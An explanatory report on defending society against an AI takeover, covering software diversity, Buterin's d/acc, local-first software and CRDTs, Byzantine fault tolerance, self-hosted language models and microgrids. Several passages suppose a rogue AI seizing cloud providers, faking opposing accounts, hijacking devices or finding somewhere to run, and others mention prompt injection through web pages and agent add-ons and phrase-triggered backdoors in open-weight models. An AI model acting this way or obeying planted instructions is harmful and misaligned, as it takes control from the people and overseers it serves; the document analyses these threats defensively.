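Critics of the monoculture argument objected that mixed systems cost more to run and keep patched, and that every added system brings new flaws. Later research partly supports both sides. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) cites a study of 2,270 vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems, which found large potential gains from combining different systems in a service built to tolerate intrusions. The best combination included OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated attacks on whole networks and found that diversity does not always improve security. The effect depended heavily on how flawed the added programs were, so replacing half of a well-maintained system with a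 worse one can make the network easier to break into. They also found that assuming flaws are independent overstates the effort an attacker needs.

### What the attacker needs

Both sides of the monoculture debate can be right, because diversity has opposite effects depending on how much of a system the attacker has to capture. Suppose again that there are five sites and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one design. The table compares five sites that share one design with five whose designs have fully independent flaws.

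| What the attacker needs | Five sites, one design | Five sites, five designs |
|---|---|---|
| Any one site | 10% | 41% |
| At least three sites | 10% | 0.9% |
| All five sites | 10% | 0.001% |

The attacker takes half a site on average in both cases. Using five designs makes losing every site very unlikely, but it quadruples the chance of losing at least one. Geer and colleagues themselves noted that a defender has to counter every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one opening.

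Whether that trade is a good one depends on how many of the sites an attacker needs to breach or stop. If all five store the same secret, a thief needs to breach only one, so using five different designs makes the theft easier. Breaching one of the large inverter makers described earlier would also be enough. If each of twelve makers had an independent 10% chance of being breached, there would be a 72% chance of at least one breach. By contrast, if a software update needs approval from three of five separate organizations, the attacker has to breach three. And if any one of five suppliers could keep a hospital running, the attacker has to stop all five.

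The rules that connect the sites therefore matter as much as their number. Chen and colleagues found that two defenses were most effective in their simulations. One was tight access control, which blocks all communication between programs unless someone has explicitly authorized it. This stops a break-in at one site from opening the next, so an attacker who needs three sites must break into each one separately. The other was to reduce the number of flaws or keep attackers from obtaining ways to exploit them. In the same simulations, adding designs kept improving security only as long as there were some flaws that the attacker could not exploit.

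## What does defensive acceleration propose?

Vitalik Buterin introduced d/acc in November 2023, during a debate about how fast technology should advance. The investor Marc Andreessen had just published a manifesto for faster progress and freer markets. The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement wanted to speed up nearly all technology, including AI, while many people who feared AI wanted to slow it down. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) replied that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone won't lead to a good direction. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" refers to an older idea, differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

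In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated the program as building technologies that shift the balance from attack toward defense without giving more power to central authorities. A national firewall run by one agency would not qualify because it concentrates power, even though it might stop many attacks. Nor would a hacking tool that anyone can download, which spreads power but helps attackers.

### The link between defense and decentralization

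Buterin argues that a society of many independent communities lasts only where each of them can protect itself easily. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, then rule by the strongest. One of his models is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power and voters settle major questions by referendum. Another is Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. In both places, the mountains made it hard to send in an army or a tax collector. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin drew a similar contrast between island powers, which he thinks tend to value freedom and trade, and the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered.

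History supports a weaker version of this. French troops overran Switzerland in 1798 and imposed a centralized republic, though it collapsed within five years. Scott limits his account of Zomia to before about 1950, because roads, aircraft and telephones have since let governments reach the hills. Buterin similarly fears that automated surveillance will remove the limits of distance and attention that used to protect people from bad rulers, and quotes a Chinese proverb about those limits, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Against an AI, d/acc needs technology to provide the protection that mountains once did. Unlike mountains, though, manufactured defenses usually have a maker who can switch them off or change them, for example with a malicious update.

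His other reason for linking the two is that a central protector can itself become a threat. He objects to plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it wisely. When he wrote, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to restrain the company, had just fired its chief executive without explaining why, then relented when employees threatened to leave. AI could make a bad protector much worse. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but a ruler with robot armies would not depend on them. A protector that commands everyone's defenses is also a control point, so an AI that took the ruler's place would have the same power.

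Buterin also says that the public doesn't trust anyone with such power. He ran nine polls on social media asking whether people would rather have one group monopolize advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to oppose central control. The polls are therefore weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

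### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defense into physical, biological, cyber and information defense. The last two both concern computers and networks, but in cyber defense people can readily agree on who the attacker is (someone emptying another person's account, for example), while in information defense they often can't.

Buterin considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated technology in the physical domain, ahead of missile defense. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blasts and radiation, so he wants people to be able to live without long supply chains. His example of a working technology is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion. Thousands of satellites and small receivers are much harder to destroy than a cable or an exchange. But Starlink passes only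 the first of Buterin's tests, because one company runs it. In July 2025 a failure in its core network software took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours. In his 2025 essay Buterin also praised solar panels and batteries, which spread the equipment among many people, though not always control over it.

Clean indoor air is the simplest of Buterin's biological defenses. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would infect three others. To stop the outbreak, masks, tests and staying at home would have to prevent two thirds of those infections. If filters and ventilation have already halved transmission, the same measures need to prevent only one third of the rest. Filters work without anyone identifying the virus or ordering a lockdown, and each building's owner can install them separately. The equipment has existed for decades, so the difficulty is getting people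 to pay for it. In January 2025 Buterin reported "growing recognition" of the value of clean air, but most buildings were still far from having filters. His story of a city that easily stops a pandemic is set in 2042. That city also makes vaccines locally from open-source instructions, but in 2025 the leading vaccine projects were still proprietary.

For cyber defense, Buterin puts most of his hope in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not just the ones a tester tries. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. Gerwin Klein and colleagues spent roughly 20 person-years on one for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, and completed it in 2009. Buterin expects AI to do this work for entire programs, and he called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring" in September 2026, according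 to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. A verified program can also pass his second test, because anyone can check the finished proof with a small program instead of trusting the company or the AI that wrote it.

But a proof covers only what its specification states, and Buterin said that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave something out. Everyone who runs the verified program would share that gap, as in Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents. Buterin also warned in October that AI could weaken the cryptography that protects encrypted messages and blockchains (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). A proof that a program applies an encryption method correctly is useless once an attacker can break the method. Verification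 is also still mostly a plan, which Ethereum intends to carry out over the next few years. Buterin says that operating systems and hardware will need to be verified too.

His favorite information defense is Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. A simple vote would favor whichever political camp had more users. Instead, the algorithm published by X models each user's rating of a note as

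predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the user's ratings tend to be, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of opinion. The algorithm infers this scale from past ratings, and it often resembles left and right. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for that side's approval and iₙ stays low. X generally shows a note only if iₙ reaches about 0.4, so a thousand favorable ratings from one side may do less to get a note shown than a few dozen from both.

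Meta and TikTok introduced versions of the method in 2025. It makes crude manipulation harder, but a patient attacker could still run accounts that appear to belong to opposing camps and then have them agree. An AI that can imitate thousands of people would be well suited to this. The companies also remain control points.

### The approaches Buterin rejects

Buterin explains why d/acc has three parts (decentralization, defense and acceleration) by describing what happens when people drop one of them.

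Some enthusiasts for decentralized AI want to spread technology as widely as possible without favoring defensive technology. Buterin thinks this might prevent one group from ruling the world, but it leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe and to a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. It also does nothing to stop AIs from overpowering humans. He doubts that many rival AIs would keep each other in check, because the strongest might improve itself and become far more capable than the rest. Nielsen agrees, arguing that information economies tend to have one or a few winners.

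Buterin's doubts come partly from trying to keep Ethereum decentralized. Its operators can choose among several independently written programs, and the community tries to prevent any one of them from running more than half the network. Social pressure brought the share of the leading program, Prysm, down from above 70% to under 45% by 2023, and Buterin stresses that the market did not do this by itself. In December 2025, a bug in Prysm cut participation in Ethereum's voting to about 75%. The network needs two thirds to make transactions final, so it kept working. At Prysm's former share, the same bug would have stopped it from finalizing transactions. The bug was an accident rather than an attack, but this is one of the few cases in which people deliberately diversified a large system and later needed that diversity.

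Some people accept defense under central control. Buterin cites an extreme scenario in which everyone wears a tag that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to check. He uses Covid as evidence against trusting central authorities. Governments funded research that may have caused the pandemic (the origin remains disputed), the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and compulsory measures provoked a political backlash. These examples show that central bodies make serious mistakes, but not that thousands of local bodies would have made fewer. Some of the response to a pandemic, such as sharing data across borders, also depends on central coordination.

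By late 2026 Buterin was applying the argument to AI companies. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he criticized "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He thought this could make the laboratories distrust each other. He preferred wider defensive capacity, broader access to open-weight models (those anyone can download), and splitting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), presumably so that no single holder could run it alone.

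The remaining approach combines decentralized defense with an attempt to slow technology down. Buterin objects that growth has done enormous good, and that whoever cheats on a slowdown will get ahead. He concedes that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far but doesn't expect such limits to hold forever. Nielsen is also uneasy about slowing technology, but he observes that people have been quite good at giving up dangerous products, even when whole industries profited from them. His examples include asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. AI is a harder case because governments may expect a military advantage from developing it secretly, which none expected from asbestos.

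In March 2026 Buterin stated his aim more modestly. According to Bankless' *Vitalik*, he proposed that Ethereum's developers see themselves as building "sanctuary technologies", and admitted that Ethereum had so far played "a very limited role in making people's lives better". Blockchain Commons, which develops open-source tools for digital identity and assets, quotes his hope of "preventing the winner from having total victory". That goal fits defense against AI takeover well, because a takeover requires lasting control.

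### Speed, dual use and open tools

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to refit the world's buildings and rewrite its software. In 2025 he replied by proposing to slow AI with legal liability for the harm it does and, if that proved too weak, a way to pause most of the world's large-scale AI hardware for a year or two. He described both as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. But he argued that a year of defensive work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency, and that AI would speed up the work.

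A year or two might be enough to repair much critical software, especially if AI does the proofs, but probably not to change ventilation systems or electricity grids, which depend on factories, permits and building crews. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reports that Buterin now considers trying to slow AI hopeless. If so, most of the criticism applies again, and d/acc depends on AI developing slowly or on partial defenses helping.

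Buterin is optimistic because, he says, one version of civilization's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. He points out that people cleaned up London's smog and are repairing the ozone layer. But people had years to see that damage and respond, and an AI takeover might leave nobody able to build the next version.

Critics also question whether anyone can sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive, and that a group could let people die by withholding a vaccine, though this would not make vaccines offensive. Buterin accepts that the boundary is blurred but thinks the distinction is still useful, like the concepts of "freedom" and "equality". He looks for tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. Air filters and stores of food easily meet that standard.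 Cyber tools often don't, because a program that finds flaws for owners to repair can also find them for intruders. Which side gains depends on who runs it first and how quickly the owners install repairs. Even formal verification, which looks purely defensive, would also protect a rogue AI's servers.

Another difficulty is that Buterin prefers open-source tools, which attackers can also read and use. This matters little for many defenses. Publishing a filter's design doesn't help a virus get through it, and well-made encryption stays secure even if everyone knows how it works. But publishing an AI model's weights gives everyone the model's abilities, including people who want to remove its safeguards. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Buterin acknowledged a narrower risk, that open models invite attacks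 designed to exploit their weaknesses. He suggested that people run models on their own machines and use cryptographic proofs to check them. Such a proof can show which model produced an answer, but not whether the model is trustworthy. Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used a downloaded model to help investigate the July 2026 attack.

Open tools may also spread control less than they seem to. Nielsen's browser is open source, so in principle he can rewrite it, but in practice he uses what its developers give him. Only a tiny fraction of people have the skill to change such software, and fewer have the time. AI could let ordinary users ask for changes in plain language, though Nielsen thinks even specifying what one wants takes great skill. In the podcast *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), Buterin discussed the risks of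 relying too heavily on automated systems.

Nielsen's deepest concern is "recipes for ruin", undiscovered technologies that would be easy to make and could destroy civilization. He thinks the only sensible way to govern them would be to avoid discovering them. Defensive technology doesn't prevent their discovery, and fast progress in general might make it more likely. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, and a good start if they do. Buterin has no real answer except his warning that a body powerful enough to police all research would be a grave danger.

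### Who pays for defense

Safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen gives the example of Covid vaccine makers, who captured almost none of the value they created, and complains that d/acc doesn't explain how to make safety more profitable. Decentralization adds to the problem because, as Buterin admits, companies often make money from the control points that d/acc would remove.

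His answer is to fund public goods in ways that don't leave one committee in charge. In quadratic funding, which he helped to invent, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, with a matching fund making up the difference:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

One donor who gives $100 secures $100 for a project, while a hundred donors who give $1 each secure $10,000, if the matching fund is large enough. This rewards popularity over wealth, so obscure but essential software receives less money. One donor can also secure the $10,000 by splitting $100 among a hundred fake accounts. In deep funding, Buterin's newer method, human jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a given result. Competing AI models extend those judgments to thousands of other projects, and the method favors the models whose judgments best match the jurors'.

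Much of the money for d/acc comes from Buterin himself. In 2021 he received a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. It paid for Balvi, a fund that supports defenses against airborne disease and requires open-source results. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $44 million, for open-source projects, according to *Ethereum Foundation Enters Austerity Phase to Enhance Long-Term Sustainability* (Miller, 2026). It was worth about $40 million at the September price given by CoinGape, so the budget for these defenses rises and falls with the cryptocurrency market. Entrepreneur First, which invests in new companies, has run a program called "def/acc" for founders working on defensive technology. Start-ups can build useful defenses, but their investors usually want a product that many customers depend on.

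In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the money. If a tenth went to resilience, that would be more than 50 times what Buterin set aside in January. The foundation compared the work to building the cybersecurity industry that protects power grids, hospitals and banks. That comparison suggests making existing systems more secure rather than dividing control over them. A bank with better security software still has the same owner and often runs on the same cloud. The foundation also has little reason to fund alternatives to OpenAI's models, because its wealth is largely its stake in the company.

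Of these funders, only Buterin and Balvi clearly require openness, and open-source code doesn't guarantee independent control. The largest sums will probably make today's control points harder to break into, which is worth doing, but won't much change how many there are.

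## What would local-first software protect?

Most of the money for resilience goes toward securing servers that people already depend on, while local-first software is meant to reduce that dependence. *Local-first software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019), from the independent research lab Ink & Switch, sets out the idea. In a cloud application such as Google Docs, the server holds the main copy of a document, and a change that never reaches the server doesn't count. In local-first software, the user's laptop or phone holds the main copy, and servers keep secondary copies for backup and sharing. Kleppmann and colleagues wanted to protect writers and designers from companies that shut down or change their terms. Local copies would also make it harder for an AI that seized a cloud provider to withhold documents from the people who wrote them.

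### Seven ideals

Kleppmann and colleagues wanted software to respond without waiting for a server, make work available on all of a user's devices, and keep running offline. They also wanted it to let several people edit together, outlive the company that made it, protect privacy, and leave users in control of their data. They then scored existing software against these seven ideals.

| Software | Ideals fully met | Main weakness |
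|---|---|---|
| Files sent by email | 4 | Only one person can comfortably edit at a time |
| Git with GitHub (used by programmers to track versions of code) | 4 | No live editing, and poor support for anything but text |
| Dropbox | 3 | Users have to combine conflicting edits by hand |
| Google Docs | 2 | The server holds the main copy |
| Trello (shared task boards) | 2 | The server holds the main copy |

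The proposers assigned the scores themselves and gave speed the same weight as the ability to work offline. The ideals that matter most for surviving an attack on the cloud are working offline, outlasting the software's maker, and user control. Ordinary files already meet all three. People still moved to Google Docs, giving up some control, because it made working together much easier. In October 2017 an automated system at Google wrongly flagged several users' documents as abusive and locked those users out of them.

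### Merging copies without a server

Copies of the same data on different devices stop matching when people edit them offline. Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), introduced in 2011, store data in a form that lets any two copies merge automatically.

A shared counter is the simplest example. Suppose devices A and B count people entering a shelter through two doors. Each device keeps a pair of numbers, with A's additions on the left and B's on the right, and raises only its own number. Both start at (0, 0). While they are out of contact, A adds 3 and B adds 2, so A holds (3, 0) and B holds (0, 2). When they reconnect, each takes the larger entry in each place:

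(max(3, 0), max(0, 2)) = (3, 2)

Both devices add up their entries and reach 5. If they had stored only their totals, 3 and 2, taking the larger would have lost two people. Adding the totals would have worked once, but if a message had arrived twice, the devices would have counted the same people twice.

Taking the larger number gives the same result however a device orders or groups the copies it merges, so messages can arrive in any order. They can also arrive more than once, because the larger of 3 and 3 is still 3. In mathematical terms, the merge is commutative, associative and idempotent. Cloud applications rely on a server to order changes and discard duplicates. CRDTs don't need one for either task, so devices can swap changes over Bluetooth, through any available server or on a USB stick. A counter that can also go down needs another pair of numbers for subtractions, since taking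 the larger entry would undo any decrease.

The same approach works for text, task lists and drawings. If one person adds a task while another ticks off a different one, the merged list shows both changes. When two people change the same detail of an item, the software keeps both values and lets the application or the user choose. For example, if two nurses enter different doses for one patient, someone has to decide which is right.

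Kleppmann and colleagues built three prototypes, which their five developers used regularly and about ten outsiders tried. Merging edits worked reliably, and conflicts were rare, partly because people naturally avoid editing the same passage at once. But the stored history of every keystroke slowed the software, and direct connections between devices often failed, depending on the users' routers. The trial was informal and its users were cooperative, so it provides little evidence about sabotage.

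### If an AI took over the cloud

If an AI shut down the large cloud providers or locked everyone else out of them, a hospital ward using local-first software could still read and update its records, and tablets in the building could exchange changes over the local network. The ward would lose its off-site backups and its easiest way to exchange records with other hospitals. Devices that connect directly also have to be switched on at the same time. Kleppmann and colleagues ran into this problem when someone shared a document and closed their laptop before the other person connected. They therefore recommend "cloud peers", servers that store and forward changes but don't hold the authoritative copy of the data.

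The messenger Signal already works partly this way, since it keeps message histories on users' phones. During the Amazon outage of October 2025, users could presumably still read their old messages.

An AI might prefer to keep the cloud running and exploit it. Local-first software can encrypt data on the user's device, so the server stores files it cannot read. An intruder who captured that server could delay or delete changes and see which devices were communicating, but would have to break into the devices or steal their keys to read the documents. This is a large improvement on a central database that exposes every user's data at once, but several control points remain beneath the application.

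| What stays central | Who controls it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates and app stores | Software makers, Apple, Google | Replace an app with one that steals or erases local data |
| Identity | Companies that run sign-in services | Lock users out or impersonate them |
| Operating systems | Mainly Microsoft, Apple and Google | Read files after the user has unlocked them |
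| Chips | A few designers and manufacturers | Exploit a hidden flaw that software can't repair |

Updates are probably the most serious gap. When CrowdStrike's update crashed users' machines, having files on their own disks didn't help them. A malicious update to a popular local-first application could erase the main copy of a document and then send the deletion to the user's other devices. Users can refuse an update, because the old version keeps working without its maker. But refusing every update leaves known flaws unfixed, which becomes more dangerous as AI gets better at finding them. Local-first software increases the number of sites and decision-makers, but most of its users may still run the same few programs and libraries.

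### When one of the devices is hostile

The shelter counter works only if both devices send accurate counts. Merging keeps the larger number, so if B sent A the pair (1000000, 2), A would accept it and no later message could lower the count. Digital signatures could stop B from changing A's entry, but B could still inflate its own.

Computer scientists call a device Byzantine if it departs from the agreed rules, whether through a fault or malice. In *Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant*, Kleppmann (2022) showed that one such device can leave honest devices with permanently different copies of the same data. In many systems, each device numbers its changes, and two devices check whether they are up to date by comparing the highest numbers they have seen. A hostile device can send one change to Alice and a different one to Bob, both labeled as its change number 1. Alice and Bob compare numbers,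 find that they match, and never discover the difference. Signatures don't prevent this, because the hostile device can sign both versions.

Kleppmann's remedy is to identify each change by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Every change also includes the hashes of the changes that came just before it, so the latest hashes cover the entire history. If Alice's and Bob's latest hashes match, they have the same changes. If not, their devices trace the history back and send each other whatever is missing. Three 256-bit hashes take up only 96 bytes, so devices can compare even long histories by exchanging little data. Each device decides whether a change is valid using only the earlier changes that the change refers to, so all honest devices make the same decision.

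This method tolerates any number of hostile devices. Systems that vote on a shared result generally need more than two thirds of the participants to be honest, and an AI could overwhelm an open vote by creating thousands of fake participants. With this method, fake participants can waste storage and slow everyone down, but they can't make honest copies diverge. Honest devices still need a route to one another that doesn't pass entirely through hostile ones, so an AI that controlled the network could cut them off from one another. Kleppmann conjectured, but did not prove, that the method works for most existing CRDTs. Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein proved a narrower result, that one subclass of CRDTs tolerates any number of Byzantine devices without having to detect their contradictory messages.

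Even when devices merge edits correctly, they can all end up with the same bad data. Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUARDTs* that Automerge and Yjs, two widely used CRDT libraries, have no access control, so by default every device can read and change everything. Their system adds signed permissions without a central authority. In their example, Alice owns a travel plan and lets Bob edit its inspection records. Bob then lets Eve, an engineer at the site, edit the record for a single valve. Each device accepts Eve's change only if it can trace the chain of permissions back to Alice. When someone steals Eve's tablet, Alice revokes Eve's permission. The devices keep the changes from Eve that Alice had already seen and drop the rest, so the thief can't get around the revocation by backdating an edit.

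The rule also discards honest work that Eve did offline before the theft if Alice hadn't seen it yet, and it can't recall data already on the stolen tablet. Alice's device is a control point, though only for that travel plan. Kuessner and colleagues prove that their design protects data against unauthorized readers and writers, and they report little overhead beyond what tolerating Byzantine devices already requires. They exclude attackers who have legitimate permission to write and use it to enter nonsense. An AI that took over a nurse's tablet would be this kind of attacker and could damage whatever the nurse could edit.

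Checking that such systems are built correctly is also at an early stage. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) describes mathematical proofs for simplified collaboration groups. The proofs do not yet cover working systems such as Matrix, a messaging network that several governments use, or Keyhive, Ink & Switch's access-control project.

### Payments, stock and other shared limits

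Some data need a single agreed answer, and merging can't supply it. Suppose an account holds $100, and its owner's phone and laptop are both offline. The phone approves a $70 payment and the laptop approves a $60 payment. Either payment alone is acceptable, but together they exceed the balance by $30. Two pharmacies that share a stock of five doses face the same problem if each promises three.

Kleppmann and Howard (2020), in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, worked out which data can do without agreement. Let S be the current data, u₁ and u₂ two changes made separately, and I a rule such as "no balance may fall below zero". A system can tolerate any number of hostile devices only if every such pair of changes satisfies

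I(S), I(S + u₁) and I(S + u₂) together imply I(S + u₁ + u₂)

Two changes that each satisfy the rule must still satisfy it when combined. Deposits pass this test, but withdrawals and choosing a unique username fail it.

The proof that no program can get around this assumes that only two devices are honest and that messages between them are slow. Each device must be able to proceed when another is unreachable, so each eventually approves its own payment. The other devices are hostile and don't warn them about the conflict. By the time the two honest devices hear from each other, the money has been spent.

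Payments therefore need either a central authority or a voting system that controls who can vote. Bitcoin does this by making votes require a lot of computing power. But many services need agreement only for certain steps. An auction can collect bids on separate devices and settle only the winner centrally. The two pharmacies could divide their stock in advance and consult each other only to transfer doses, though one might then run out while the other had plenty. Adding agreement everywhere is a poor fix. Mao, Zhang and colleagues note in *Making CRDTs Not So Eventual* that doing so naively removes the speed that makes CRDTs attractive.

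Local-first software protects manuals, plans, medical notes and maps better than it protects money or rationed supplies. Those documents would help people cope and organize after an attack, but money and supplies would be more useful to an AI trying to buy things, pay people or decide who receives food.

### Running AI on one's own computer

Cloud AI services bring back the dependence that local-first software is meant to remove, since a user's notes may be stored on a laptop while the only tool for searching them runs in a data center. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) describes running a language model at home instead. He uses Qwen3.5 35B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a laptop with a high-end Nvidia graphics chip, it produces about 90 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and he finds anything below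 50 annoyingly slow. He also keeps a copy of Wikipedia and technical manuals on his disk, so the model can answer many questions without the internet.

Most of his precautions limit what the model can do. It usually runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it sees only the files he has chosen. It can read his email and Signal messages and write to him, but he must confirm any message to someone else. For a cryptocurrency wallet, he suggests letting an AI spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. These limits matter because running a model locally doesn't make it trustworthy. A malicious web page can contain hidden instructions that an AI agent obeys. Buterin also quotes security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the add-ons they had seen for OpenClaw, a popular agent program.

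He wants risky actions to require approval from both the person and the AI, hoping that people and models fail in different ways. A capable attacker would look for a message that fools both.

Local models remove one control point, because no company can withdraw or alter a model that is already on the user's disk. But the maker could have trained a back door into the model before releasing it, so that a particular phrase makes it serve someone else. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal how the model was trained, and a million laptops with the same model would share any back door. People could reduce this risk by using models from several makers. Local hardware might also give a rogue AI somewhere to run.

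Local models are also weaker. Buterin's model wrote a working game of Snake on its first attempt, but it failed at an unfamiliar cryptographic task that he eventually gave to Claude. He says local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most. The models have improved since April. Willison, a programmer who tests such models, called the newer Qwen 3.8 27B excellent for its size, though prone to overthinking. Meta has also released a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer. But the best cloud models have improved too, so anyone who depends on frontier-level help will probably still need them. Buterin also warns readers not to assume his setup is secure.

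### Leaving foreign clouds, and Ukraine's move toward them

Local-first software was still niche in 2026. Ink & Switch has recently concentrated on Keyhive and on Patchwork, an environment for collaborative documents. Public bodies have made larger moves away from foreign cloud companies, mainly by switching to open-source programs on servers that they or local firms run. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's software. The International Criminal Court chose a German open-source office package that autumn, after US sanctions raised fears that it could lose access to American services. France plans to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams in its civil service with a state-run video service by 2027.

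These governments worry more about foreign pressure and cost than about AI. Their decisions add independent deciders, but a ministry's server is still a control point for everyone who works there. It may also be easier to break into than Microsoft's or Google's, since few governments can match those companies' security teams. Public ownership doesn't guarantee backups either. A fire at a South Korean government data center in September 2025 took 647 systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup.

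Ukraine, by contrast, moved state data to foreign companies' clouds because it feared physical destruction. Its law had kept the data on servers inside the country, many in government buildings within range of Russian missiles. Parliament changed the law on February 17, 2022, a week before the full-scale invasion. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices, and over the following months Ukraine copied more than 10 petabytes of data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft, which also took in government data, said that an early missile strike hit a Ukrainian government data center. Both companies had a commercial interest in telling this story, but software on local computers alone would probably have protected national tax and property registers less well.

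The cloud helped because Russia could bomb Kyiv but did not control Amazon or Microsoft. An AI that held administrators' accounts at those companies could easily reach the foreign copies, but perhaps not a disk in a ministry basement. Human hackers may already have reached copies abroad when they disabled Ukraine's state registers in December 2024. A pro-Russian group claimed that it had also deleted backups in Poland. Ukraine restored the registers over the following weeks.

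A government that fears both missiles and intruders needs enough separate copies of its data that no single attack can reach them all. Estonia keeps backups of important registers in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, on servers it controls. Encrypted copies in a commercial cloud would add more locations, provided the government kept the keys itself. The most useful addition against a hostile AI would be a copy that staff disconnect from every network after each update, kept with the software and hardware needed to read it. Staff would have to practice restoring from it, and a restore would lose any changes made since the last update.

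## Can distributed energy keep the power on under attack?

A disconnected backup is useless without electricity for the computer that reads it. Distributed energy (many small generators and batteries near their users) could provide that electricity when large power stations or long-distance lines fail. A grid with many small generators also loses less power when any one of them stops. But most solar installations lack the equipment needed to keep a building or a town running after the grid has collapsed.

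### How a grid stays stable

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators must match what users draw from second to second. In Europe, the current alternates at 50 hertz (50 cycles a second), and the large generators turn in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the extra load slows them down and the frequency falls. Their heavy rotating parts slow this fall for a few seconds, which gives reserve plants and batteries time to raise output automatically. If the frequency still drops to about 49 hertz, relays start cutting off groups of customers, which is called load shedding, to save the rest of the grid.

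A large grid can absorb large shocks. In 2023 two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same moment, removing 2.66 gigawatts (GW) of generation. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz because generators across the continent shared the load, according to SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), the full version of the DNV assessment discussed earlier. A town running alone on two equal generators would lose half its supply if one stopped, with no outside generators to make up the loss.

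Operators also have to control voltage, which varies from place to place, whereas frequency is nearly the same across the whole grid. They do this partly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the lines without delivering energy. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when voltage or frequency becomes abnormal. European standards require solar inverters to disconnect when the frequency leaves the range of 47.5 to 51.5 hertz, or when the voltage stays below 85% or above 110% of normal. Each disconnection can make conditions worse for the remaining generators, so an attacker who disturbs part of a grid may cause equipment they never broke into to disconnect.

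### What a microgrid needs

A microgrid is a small electricity network, such as one serving a hospital site or a village, that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone, which engineers call islanding. Ordinary rooftop solar can't do this, so a house with solar panels can lose power in an outage even when the sun is shining. Its inverter times its current to match the grid's voltage and has nothing to follow when the grid goes down. European standards also require the inverter to switch off in an outage, partly to protect repair crews from lines they expect to be dead.

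To run alone, a microgrid needs local generation, a switch that isolates it from the main grid and, if it relies on the sun or wind, storage. At least one generator or "grid-forming" inverter has to set the voltage and frequency that the other equipment follows. A controller has to disconnect less important loads when supply runs short and reduce solar output when the battery is full. The microgrid also needs a way to restart after a complete shutdown, known as a black start. If the battery runs completely flat, the inverter may be unable to start when the sun comes up, so designers keep some charge in reserve.

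Suppose a rural clinic uses 5 kilowatts (kW) on average, or 120 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. It has 20 kW of solar panels and a battery with 60 kWh of usable energy. The panels produce about 80 kWh on a summer day and 20 kWh on a winter day. By running only its vaccine refrigerators, lights, radio and a few medical devices, the clinic can reduce its use to 1.5 kW, or 36 kWh a day. Starting with a full battery, it can run for

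days = battery energy ÷ (daily use − daily solar output)

| Conditions | Everything running | Essential equipment only |
|---|---|---|
| No sun at all | 12 hours | 40 hours |
| Winter | About 14 hours | Almost 4 days |
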